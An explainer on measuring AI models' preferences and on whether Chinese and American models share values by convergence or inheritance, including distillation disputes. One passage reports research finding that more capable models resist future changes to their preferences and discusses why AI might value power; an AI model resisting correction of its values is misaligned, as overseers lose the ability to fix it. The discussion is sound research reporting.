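# Chinese language models in studies that compare the preferences of many AI models

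## How researchers measure what a language model prefers

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring what these models prefer. They make a model choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times, then look for a set of numbers that reproduces the choices. Comparing models from many companies raises the question of where preferences come from. If models built in China and the United States rank outcomes alike, they may have developed that ranking separately or learned it from common sources.

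Models from different developers could draw on common sources at several stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, typically using people's ratings of its answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out that the text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that the raters may apply different value systems to the same comparison. Some developers also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Two companies with no dealings could still end up with similar models if they used the same web pages, or if both trained on a third company's outputs.

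"Chinese model" here means a language model developed by a company based in China, whatever data or starting weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) the company used. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi appear most often in this research. Fortune (2026) also names Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Z.ai among the companies with top-ten models in mid-July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent access to models. Classifying models by company is a little arbitrary, because a company in one country can build on weights from another. For example, the coding company Cursor has said that it built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, but Composer 2 is not Chinese under this definition.

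### From a question to a percentage

Most of the studies follow a procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a project led from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. A prompt (the text that a model receives) shows two of these as Option A and Option B and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with only the letter of its choice. This format is called a forced choice because it offers no option for indifference or refusal. Critics dispute how much anyone can learn from answers to such an unusual question.

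Researchers present each pair of options in both orders, because a model may favor one letter regardless of which option it labels. When Mazeika and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference, which the answer format gave the model no way to state. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and it markedly improved the later fit across a wide range of models.

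A language model also gives varying answers to the same prompt, because it draws its words at random from a probability distribution. So the researchers ask every question ten times in each order. If a model picks the car in 17 of the 20 answers, they record a choice probability of 85%.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking a model about all of them would take a great many queries. In the version of the study that appeared at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues query 8,965 pairs, about 7%, which still requires about 179,000 answers per model. An algorithm chooses the pairs. It starts with a random set in which every outcome is compared with two others, and fits provisional utilities to the answers. It then favours pairs whose outcomes have similar utilities and have been compared few times so far, and refits the utilities after each batch.

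In a comparison between countries, the language of the prompt could matter as much as the order. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the questions in seven languages, including Chinese, and the resulting utilities correlated strongly across languages. Both models are American, so we can't tell from this check whether Qwen or Kimi would be equally consistent.

### Fitting the numbers

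A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a language model prefers. A simple ranking would be enough if the model always chose the same way and never contradicted itself. Because real choices are less consistent, researchers use a random utility model, a statistical model that treats each choice as a comparison between two noisy scores. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the two common versions to Thurstone in 1927 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

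The Thurstonian model gives every outcome a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) instead of a fixed score. The curve for outcome x has a mean μx, which serves as its utility, and a variance σx², which says how much the score wobbles from one answer to the next. On each question the model behaves as if it drew one score from each curve and picked the higher. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian: its mean is the difference of the means and its variance is the sum of the variances. The chance that x wins is the chance that this difference comes out above zero:

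P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.32. The means differ by 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8, so the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. If each variance were 2 instead, the formula would give Φ(0.4), or about 66%. Fitting works backwards from the observed percentages. A computer adjusts all 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones.

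Bradley–Terry uses a different curve and has no separate variances. Each outcome gets a single score θ, and

P(x preferred to y) = e^θx / (e^θx + e^θy)

so only the gap between the two scores counts. A gap of 0.8 gives 69% here, and reaching 84% takes a gap of about 1.67. The units of the two models therefore don't match, though on most data one would expect them to produce much the same order. Equal variances bring them closer still, since the Thurstonian model then also depends on nothing but the gap; *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies that special case as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model.

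*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley–Terry version to newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a lighter procedure. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the dashboard, asks the model for a brief reason before each choice, takes one answer for each order of the options, and drops refusals. It then converts the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. It also uses different kinds of questions, such as which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence. Differences between the dashboard and the 2025 study may therefore come from the questions as easily as from the models.

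Neither formula determines a zero point. Adding 5 to every mean leaves all the predictions unchanged, and in the Thurstonian case so does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. A utility of 1.0 in one model therefore cannot be compared directly with a utility of 1.0 in another.

### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others

Coherence is how well one model's choices fit a single utility function, with few cycles such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers usually test it by fitting utilities to the model's choices on some pairs of options, then counting how often the model chose the higher-utility option in the remaining pairs. Mazeika and colleagues ran this test on a simulated responder that answers at random and got 50.3%; GPT-4o scored 92.0%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reuses the Thurstonian fit, requires a fit to score 85% before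 the experiment continues.

This test is lenient because it reduces each probability to a win or a loss. If the fit predicts that a model will choose an option 55% of the time and the model actually chooses it 95% of the time, the prediction still counts as correct. High accuracy shows that the utilities are in roughly the right order, but it is weaker evidence of the distances between them, which comparisons across models depend on.

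A model's choices can also be inconsistent in ways that noise cannot explain. Chawla and colleagues tested seven models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, on sets of 50 items such as jokes, city populations and moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a runaway car must hit somebody. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Under either formula, the outcome with the higher score wins more than half the time, so no set of scores can produce this cycle. Controlling for the wording, order and labels of the options did not remove such inconsistencies, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. However, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for their largest models.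 Part of the difference may come from the options, since it is easier to choose consistently between very different things, such as kayaks and asteroids, than among 50 fairly similar people.

Similarity is how closely two models' utilities agree. Two models can each be perfectly coherent and still disagree about everything. To measure similarity, researchers list each model's utilities in the same order of outcomes, treat each list as a vector, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

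Suppose one model gives three outcomes the utilities (1, 0, −1) and another gives them (2, 0, −2). The products add up to 4 and the lengths are √2 and √8, so the cosine is 4/√16 = 1. The scale doesn't affect the cosine, and both models rank the outcomes in the same order with the same relative spacing. If the second model's utilities were (1, −1, 0) instead, both models would still rank the first outcome highest but would order the other two differently. The products would add up to 1 and each length would be √2, so the cosine would be 0.5. If the second model's utilities were exactly reversed, at (−1, 0, 1), the cosine would be −1.

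The cosine can mislead because the scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to every number in the second comparison gives (11, 10, 9) and (11, 9, 10), which raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.997 even though neither model's preferences have changed. The cosine means little unless each list is first centred on zero, which makes it equal to the ordinary correlation coefficient.

Coherence and similarity are different properties, but a model's coherence affects its measured similarity to other models. If a weak model answers mostly by chance, its fitted utilities are mostly noise, and a random list of 500 numbers will have a cosine similarity near zero with any other list. As models improve and the noise shrinks, measured similarity can rise even if the models' underlying tendencies were alike from the start. A low similarity score for a small Qwen model is therefore poor evidence of distinctively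 Chinese values.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts describe news about the world without saying what the world was like before. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may therefore assign little utility to hearing that it has been, and two models' utilities could differ because their beliefs differ. The researchers report little distortion from this in practice, but say a common baseline would help most when comparing models.

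### Exchange rates

Utilities can also express trade-offs between amounts. An exchange rate is how many units of one good (such as lives in one country) a fitted utility function treats as equal to one unit of another. To get one, Mazeika and colleagues include outcomes with different quantities of each good, fit utilities to all of them, and then draw a curve through the points for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

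N is the quantity and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope a measures how fast utility grows with quantity, and the intercept b is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 is zero. The logarithm makes returns diminish, so going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The researchers leave out any good whose points lie too far from the curve.

Suppose two goods both have a slope of 1, and the first has an intercept 2.3 higher. One unit of the first good has the same utility as N units of the second when ln N = 2.3, which makes N about 10. The rate stays at about ten to one for any quantity because equal slopes keep the curves a constant distance apart. Mazeika and colleagues used this type of calculation to get their figure for GPT-4o of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The figure is derived from fitted curves, not from any single answer the model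 gave.

When two goods have different slopes, the exchange rate between them changes with quantity. With the same intercepts as before and a slope of 2 for the second good, one unit of the first good equals about 3.2 units of the second, ten units equal about ten, and a hundred units equal only about 32. The first good therefore looks about three times as valuable as the second at one unit and about a third as valuable at a hundred. Any exchange rate from curves like these should be reported with a quantity, and a ranking of countries by the value of a life could reverse depending on how many lives are compared.

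### A finding and two explanations

Utility convergence is the finding that different models' fitted utilities grow more alike as the models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced the term, ordered models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and compared their utilities using cosine similarity. Qwen was the only Chinese model family in that comparison. The finding does not show why the utilities grow more alike, or whether the models arrived at them independently.

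Capable models may have similar values because capability itself leads each of them there separately, an explanation known as independent convergence. The rival explanation is inheritance, in which models have similar values because they learned from the same text, the same training methods or one another's outputs. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards a form of inheritance, since they suspect that overlapping pre-training data drives the pattern. Both explanations could account for part of the resemblance. Researchers could test them by comparing equally capable models that share little training material, which should still agree under independent convergence but diverge under inheritance.

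## The view that capable models converge on similar values

Most of the support for the idea that capability itself leads models to similar values comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that more capable models have more similar utilities and more coherent preferences. Coherence matters because a model whose preferences constantly contradict each other has no settled ranking for another model to share.

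### Coherence rises with capability

Mazeika and colleagues plotted several measures of coherence against MMLU score. One is decisiveness. If a model picks the same option in 90% of its answers to a question, its confidence on that question is 90%, and an even split gives the minimum of 50%. Average confidence rose with MMLU score, with a correlation of 0.87, and GPT-4o reached 90.3%. The simulated responder that answers at random got 58.7%. (It gets more than 50% because twenty coin flips seldom split exactly ten and ten.)

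Cycles became rarer as MMLU scores rose, and some models had rates below 1%, though GPT-4o does not seem to be one of them. The paper gives GPT-4o's rate as a logarithm, −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the base is 10, as on the accompanying chart. The random responder's −0.484 would be about 33%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out pairs more accurately as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of 0.76.

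These measures describe only a model's answers, so the team also examined the activations of some models, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces when a model reads a piece of text. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of those numbers, to predict an outcome's utility from the activations that its description produced. The probes did little better than chance in the smallest model, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, but in Llama 3.3 70B they came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. In a layer-by-layer comparison of Qwen2.5 7B and 72B with two Llama models of similar sizes, prediction error was lower in the larger models. This is one of the few coherence results that show Qwen and Llama side by side. The probe results show that the activations contain enough information to recover the utilities, but they can't show that a model uses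 this information when it chooses.

A model's ranking of outcomes that are certain doesn't determine how it ranks gambles. An agent has the expected utility property if it values a gamble at the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 0.6 and $0 has a utility of −0.4, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0.1. Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of outcomes, fitted their utilities from the model's choices as they did for the other outcomes, and measured how far each was from its weighted average. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller errors (a correlation of −0.87). In other cases, the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the candidates who might win. Errors in these cases also shrank as MMLU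 scores rose, but the correlation was weaker (−0.68).

I find this more impressive than the good fit on held-out pairs, because utilities with the right order but the wrong spacing would give the wrong weighted averages.

The team also tested whether models value some things as means to others, using 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either wins it or burns out and leaves the company. He wins it 70% of the time if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. If the promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.4 and not working hard −0.6. More capable models came closer to this pattern (the correlation between error and MMLU score was −0.56). The trend vanished when the researchers substituted implausible probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

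Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models named that option in over 60% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did in 36.6%. This test avoids the A-or-B format, but it still measures what models say, not whether they would give something up to act on a preference.

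### Utilities that grow more alike

Mazeika and colleagues compared the rankings of 21 models by computing the cosine similarity between each pair. They arranged the results in a grid ordered by MMLU score, from the lowest scorer, Qwen2.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters, or weights), to the highest, GPT-4o. Similarity rises towards the corner where the strongest models are compared with each other, and the team reports that this holds across model families. The grid shows similarity by color and prints no values, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4o is closer to Qwen2.5 72B or to Llama 3.1 405B.

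A second chart shows the spread of utilities among models of similar ability. For each model, the team took the four others with the nearest MMLU scores, computed the standard deviation of the five utilities for each outcome, and averaged over the outcomes. This spread fell almost in a straight line as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Some of that smoothness comes from the method, because models next to each other in the ranking usually share most of their neighbors, so their points on the chart can't differ much. The spread is also meaningful only if every model's utilities are on a common scale.

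The third piece of evidence comes from models' political preferences. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 policy proposals for the United States, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and fitted each model's utilities for them. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and other political entities. They then mapped the models and the simulated politicians and entities together using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points differ most. The main direction separates left from right and accounts for 74.0% of the variation; the next accounts for 8.8%. Most models, including Qwen2.5 72B, are close together on the map.

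This map is a weak test of whether Chinese models differ from American ones. All the proposals are American and much of the variation comes from the politicians, so the map mainly shows American political disagreements. Qwen and GPT-4o could differ sharply about Chinese institutions without this affecting their positions on the map.

### The Chinese models behind the result

The study's appendix lists 33 chat models. The 14 Chinese ones are all Qwen models: seven sizes of Qwen1.5, from 1.8B to 110B, and seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B. The version that appeared at NeurIPS later in 2025 has the same list.

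| Developer | Models in the similarity grid | Models in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 14 |
| Meta (Llama) | 8 | 9 |
| Google (Gemma) | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 3 | 3 |
| Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 0 | 1 |
| xAI (Grok) | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 33 |

The main text gives a smaller total, of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, without naming them. The grid contains exactly 18 models with downloadable weights and three from OpenAI, which suggests that the total consists of these plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. If so, the main results did not include the Qwen1.5 models, and the evidence for utility convergence in Chinese models comes only from seven sizes of Qwen2.5.

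Alibaba is the only Chinese developer in the grid, so traits typical of Chinese models can't be separated from traits typical of Alibaba's. Seven sizes of one model are also far from seven independent observations, since a developer normally trains them with much the same data and methods. This is also true of Meta's models. Together the two companies supply 15 of the 21 models in the grid and seven of the eight weakest, so much of the change from weak to strong models occurs within two product lines. Qwen2.5 72B is the only Chinese model among the six highest scorers.

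The grid still compares the two countries, since 98 of its 210 pairs match a Qwen model with an American one. Including several sizes from one developer also helps test whether shared training text is enough to make two models value the same things. If it were, Qwen2.5 0.5B should resemble GPT-4o about as much as Qwen2.5 72B does. The general trend suggests that it doesn't, so size seems to matter even when the developer and most of the data stay the same. Larger models may absorb more from the text, reason their way to similar values, or simply give less noisy answers.

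### Moral dilemmas across 75 configurations

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) adds a second Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and uses a different measure. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash and collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Takemoto put similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration is a particular size, version and reasoning mode, so a model tested both with and without extended reasoning can count twice. Standard configurations judged 10,000 scenarios each, and reasoning configurations judged 5,000 each.

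The scenarios vary nine factors, including the characters' age, sex and social status, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated the average change in the probability of a choice when only that factor changes. If being young instead of elderly raises a character's chance of being spared from 30% to 70%, the effect of age is 0.4. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for the average human respondent. The distance D between a model and the human average is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers.

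Larger models were closer to the human average. With S for the number of parameters, the fitted relationship was

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

with a standard error of 0.01 on the exponent. Multiplying the size by ten multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, a reduction of 21%. Going from one billion parameters to a thousand billion only halves it. The fit has an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for about half of the variation in (the logarithm of) distance. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates from published literature, because their developers don't disclose them.

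Qwen and DeepSeek, the two Chinese families, follow this pattern and lie near the common line. Llama and Gemma also follow the pattern. In one version of the analysis, size, release date and reasoning mode together explained 50% of the variation, and fitting a separate line for each family raised this only to 52%. This makes a large difference between Chinese and American families unlikely, but the comparison is coarse because each family has between 8 and 19 configurations and one of the five is a mixed group of all the remaining models.

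Two models equally far from the human average can still disagree with each other. If each is at a distance of 0.5, they could differ from the average in opposite directions and be as much as 1.0 apart. The distance between two models can't exceed the sum of their distances from the human average, so if both distances halve, the largest possible disagreement halves too. The result therefore supports convergence indirectly. It doesn't show whether Chinese models are closer to Chinese respondents than to American ones, because the human average combines respondents from every country.

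Larger models also cluster more tightly around the fitted line, though Takemoto judges this by looking at the chart, not by a statistical test. Takemoto suggests that large models may be approaching a common moral profile that reflects the diversity of their training data, or that they may be more consistent and predictable without sharing one set of values.

After controlling for size, a later release date made no detectable difference (p = 0.76), but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show. Release date did matter in a study of a different kind of judgment. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared which sentences people and models highlight in 120 web documents, using 18 model set-ups from 11 companies in three countries. Agreement between models rose with size, but most with recency.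 Two models from 2024 agreed at a level of 0.056, and two from 2026 at 0.178. The median for all pairs of models was 0.093, compared with 0.040 for human readers.

Highlighting a sentence is a judgment of importance, not a moral one, so I wouldn't rely on this much as evidence about values. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another. On this task, models are becoming more similar to one another without becoming unusually similar to people. The strong effect of recency is consistent with developers increasingly sharing training methods and data, but newer models are also usually more capable.

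### Two accounts of the trend

Mazeika and colleagues explain the similarity by inheritance from overlapping pre-training data. They argue by analogy that large models' descriptions of the world tend to converge with scale, and that their evaluations of it may do the same. But the analogy can also support the view that models develop similar values independently, if they would reach similar descriptions even from different text.

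The argument would be that much of what anybody prefers depends on beliefs about consequences. A model's ranking of a carbon tax depends on what it believes the tax would do, and in the scenario about Bob, the value of hard work depends on the odds of a promotion. Because accurate beliefs all describe the same world, two developers with entirely separate collections of text could train models that agree on most facts. If those models start with even roughly similar aims, they should end up agreeing about hundreds of outcomes. Greater capability would bring them closer by correcting their errors.

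Takemoto found that models using extended reasoning were about 16% closer to the human average than standard models of the same size, which fits this account well. Thinking longer before answering adds no pre-training text, so it could be a way for capability alone to change a model's judgments. However, the reasoning group includes models that received additional training as well as models with a thinking mode switched on. A cleaner test would compare the same weights with thinking on and off.

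### Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

The argument requires models to form similar internal representations from different data, and researchers have tested this directly. A model's representation of a sentence is the set of activations that the sentence produces in the model. Sentences with related meanings tend to have similar activations, so researchers can compare two models by checking whether the similarities between sentences follow the same pattern in both.

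Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that models approach a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in architecture and training data, or when some model text and others model images. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the proposed mechanism is that neural networks are biased toward simple, statistically efficient solutions, and that this bias strengthens with scale, leaving fewer possible representations for large models.

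Recent tests have had mixed results, partly because there are different ways to compare two maps. A global measure compares the whole pattern of distances between sentences. A neighborhood measure counts how many of each sentence's nearest neighbors are the same in both models. Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's size can inflate the raw scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the sentences so that the two maps no longer matched, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that after this correction, larger models still agreed more about which sentences are close together, but the trend largely disappeared from the global measures.

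By contrast, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds strong global agreement and weaker local agreement across a range of open-weight models. The two results may be compatible, since global agreement could be strong at every size without increasing with size. The cosine between two models' lists of utilities could also be high despite local disagreement. The 500 outcomes range from asteroid strikes to gifts of $500,000, so two models could score highly by agreeing about the extremes while ranking similar outcomes quite differently.

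A key question in comparing Chinese and American models is whether models trained on different languages still represent the world in the same way. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies this using invented languages that share their deeper grammatical rules but differ in their surface rules. Its predictions approximately agree with measurements on real language models. This makes it more plausible that a model trained on a lot of Chinese text could represent the world in much the same way as one trained mostly on English.

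Similarity can also come from how developers build models rather than from what the models learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers models from 1.5B to 72B parameters, reports that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The untrained networks scored 0.864 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), where 1 means identical, and the trained ones scored 0.612. If that is right, training on text made the models less alike. However, Gröger and colleagues found global measures such as CKA unreliable without correction, so the high score for untrained networks may reflect a fault in the measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also used CKA, and found that the type of architecture predicted similarity better than the company or the origin of the training data did. A neighborhood measure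 was inconclusive on the same question.

Models may also have the least in common where values are concerned. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared models' ratings of meaning with people's on several dimensions. Larger models matched people better on most of them, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive). The suggested reason is that text contains a lot of information about subjects like time and perception, but less about feeling and agency. Preferences over outcomes presumably depend a good deal on who gets hurt and how badly.

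### From shared facts to shared values

The analogy has a deeper problem that better measurements of representations would not fix. A model that is wrong about the world predicts text badly, so training tends to correct its factual mistakes. It's unclear what would correct its values. Some philosophers believe that careful reasoning can discover moral truths, in which case capable models might converge on them as they do on facts. Nick Bostrom, on the other hand, has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, capable models could all understand the world perfectly and still have completely different goals.

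Models could converge independently without moral truths if some values are useful whatever else one wants. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, and an agent that lets others rewrite its goals is less likely to achieve them. So one might expect capable models to converge on valuing power and resisting changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues tested for both and found that models with higher MMLU scores were less willing to accept future reversals of their own preferences (a correlation of −0.64). But MMLU scores had little correlation with how much models valued power that involves no physical force (0.12), and models with higher scores valued coercive power less (−0.64). Usefulness can't explain that last result, since coercive power is one of the most useful means to other goals. Human disapproval of coercion, learned from text or from post-training, seems a better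 explanation.

The way models discount the future also looks inherited. The team offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years, and measured how quickly money lost value with delay. More capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops quickly at first and then more slowly. People tend to discount this way too, and economists often regard it as a flaw because it leads people to make plans and then abandon them as the time to act approaches. Exponential discounting, which avoids this problem, did not fit better as models improved, though I would have expected it to if models were reasoning their way to a consistent set of values.

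It is also easy to make a model express different values without changing its capability. When Llama 3.3 70B answered as different politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and it moved away from the other models on the political map.

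A defender of independent convergence can reply that playing a role is not the same as holding a value, that an 8B model is too weak to have converged on anything, and that what matters is where highly capable models settle by default. That is reasonable, but the default is also what post-training shapes most directly. Developers in both countries aim to produce a helpful assistant that people will want to use, so their models could have similar defaults because the companies were trying to build similar products.

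## The view that Chinese models inherit values from shared data and Western models

On the inheritance view, Qwen and GPT-4o may rank outcomes similarly because they learned from much the same web pages and then learned to be assistants from similar examples. If so, their agreement is closer to one observation than to two, just as two people's matching answers are much weaker evidence if both copied from the same book than if they worked separately. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the web pages, but the examples and American models' outputs may matter too.

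A standard formula shows how much evidence can be lost this way. If n observations all have a correlation of r with one another because of their common sources, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent observations. The 21 models in Mazeika and colleagues' similarity grid would count as 21 if r were zero, as seven if r were 0.1, and as fewer than two if r were 0.5. Nobody knows the right value for language models, and it must vary from pair to pair, but even a small one makes the number of models much less impressive.

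### Shared text and shared examples

Pre-training text is the least controversial route by which Chinese models could inherit values. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its first language model describes removing duplicates across 91 releases of the archive. Alibaba and Moonshot describe their training text in broad categories such as web text and code. None of the three companies publishes its training text, so outsiders can't measure how much it overlaps with OpenAI's or with that of the other two companies.

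The web also contains a lot of text from American chatbots. When DeepSeek published its paper on the R1 reasoning model in *Nature* in 2025, it said it had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models to the pre-training data, but that some of the web pages in the data contained many answers from those models. This may be why DeepSeek-V3 sometimes told users in December 2024 that it was ChatGPT, though deliberate distillation would also explain it.

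Public training datasets are a second route. In 2023, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers, and published them as the Alpaca dataset. UltraFeedback, which researchers in China released the same year, contains GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers. Developers who train on UltraFeedback copy GPT-4's judgments about which answers are better, which is closer to copying a model's values than training on the answers in Alpaca.

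It isn't clear whether Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi learned from either dataset. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 does mention open-source data as one source of questions for its reward model, which scores answers so that further training can push the assistant towards high-scoring ones. Alibaba's criteria for judging the answers included truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, almost the same as the "helpful, honest and harmless" that Anthropic's researchers proposed in 2021. Similar instructions to raters could make the assistants alike even without shared data.

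### What American companies allege, and the replies

Deliberate distillation is the most disputed route. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News International. In written testimony to the committee, Yusuf Mahmood pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1. However, external data need not come from an American model.

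Later that month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first detailed allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run a larger campaign, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic gave much higher figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and alleged that Claude's written-out reasoning had helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

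| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, as first alleged | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July | coding, data analysis, agents, computer vision, reasoning |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million from April to June | over 151 million from May to July | software engineering, agents, long tasks, reasoning |

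These figures count requests, not training examples, and a developer may discard much of what it collects. Anthropic attributes the campaigns using internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, most of which outsiders can't inspect. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to companies doing it covertly and without permission. This dispute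 doesn't affect the question of values, because a model would learn the same things from data its developer had bought legally.

In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes AI experts who saw no evidence for the accusation. China rejected the accusation too and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

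Xian's reply makes it very unlikely that Fable 5 influenced K3's pre-training, but two weeks might be enough for a short final round of post-training. The reply also doesn't address older Claude models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about Fable 5 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic's September report gives that claim little support. It describes the Moonshot campaign mainly in terms of Opus, another line of Claude models, and lists Fable as a target only in its account of Z.ai.

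The agencies' dates also conflict with their list of source models. They allege that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on outputs collected between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after that period. DeepSeek could have used their outputs for later updates to V3, but not for the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

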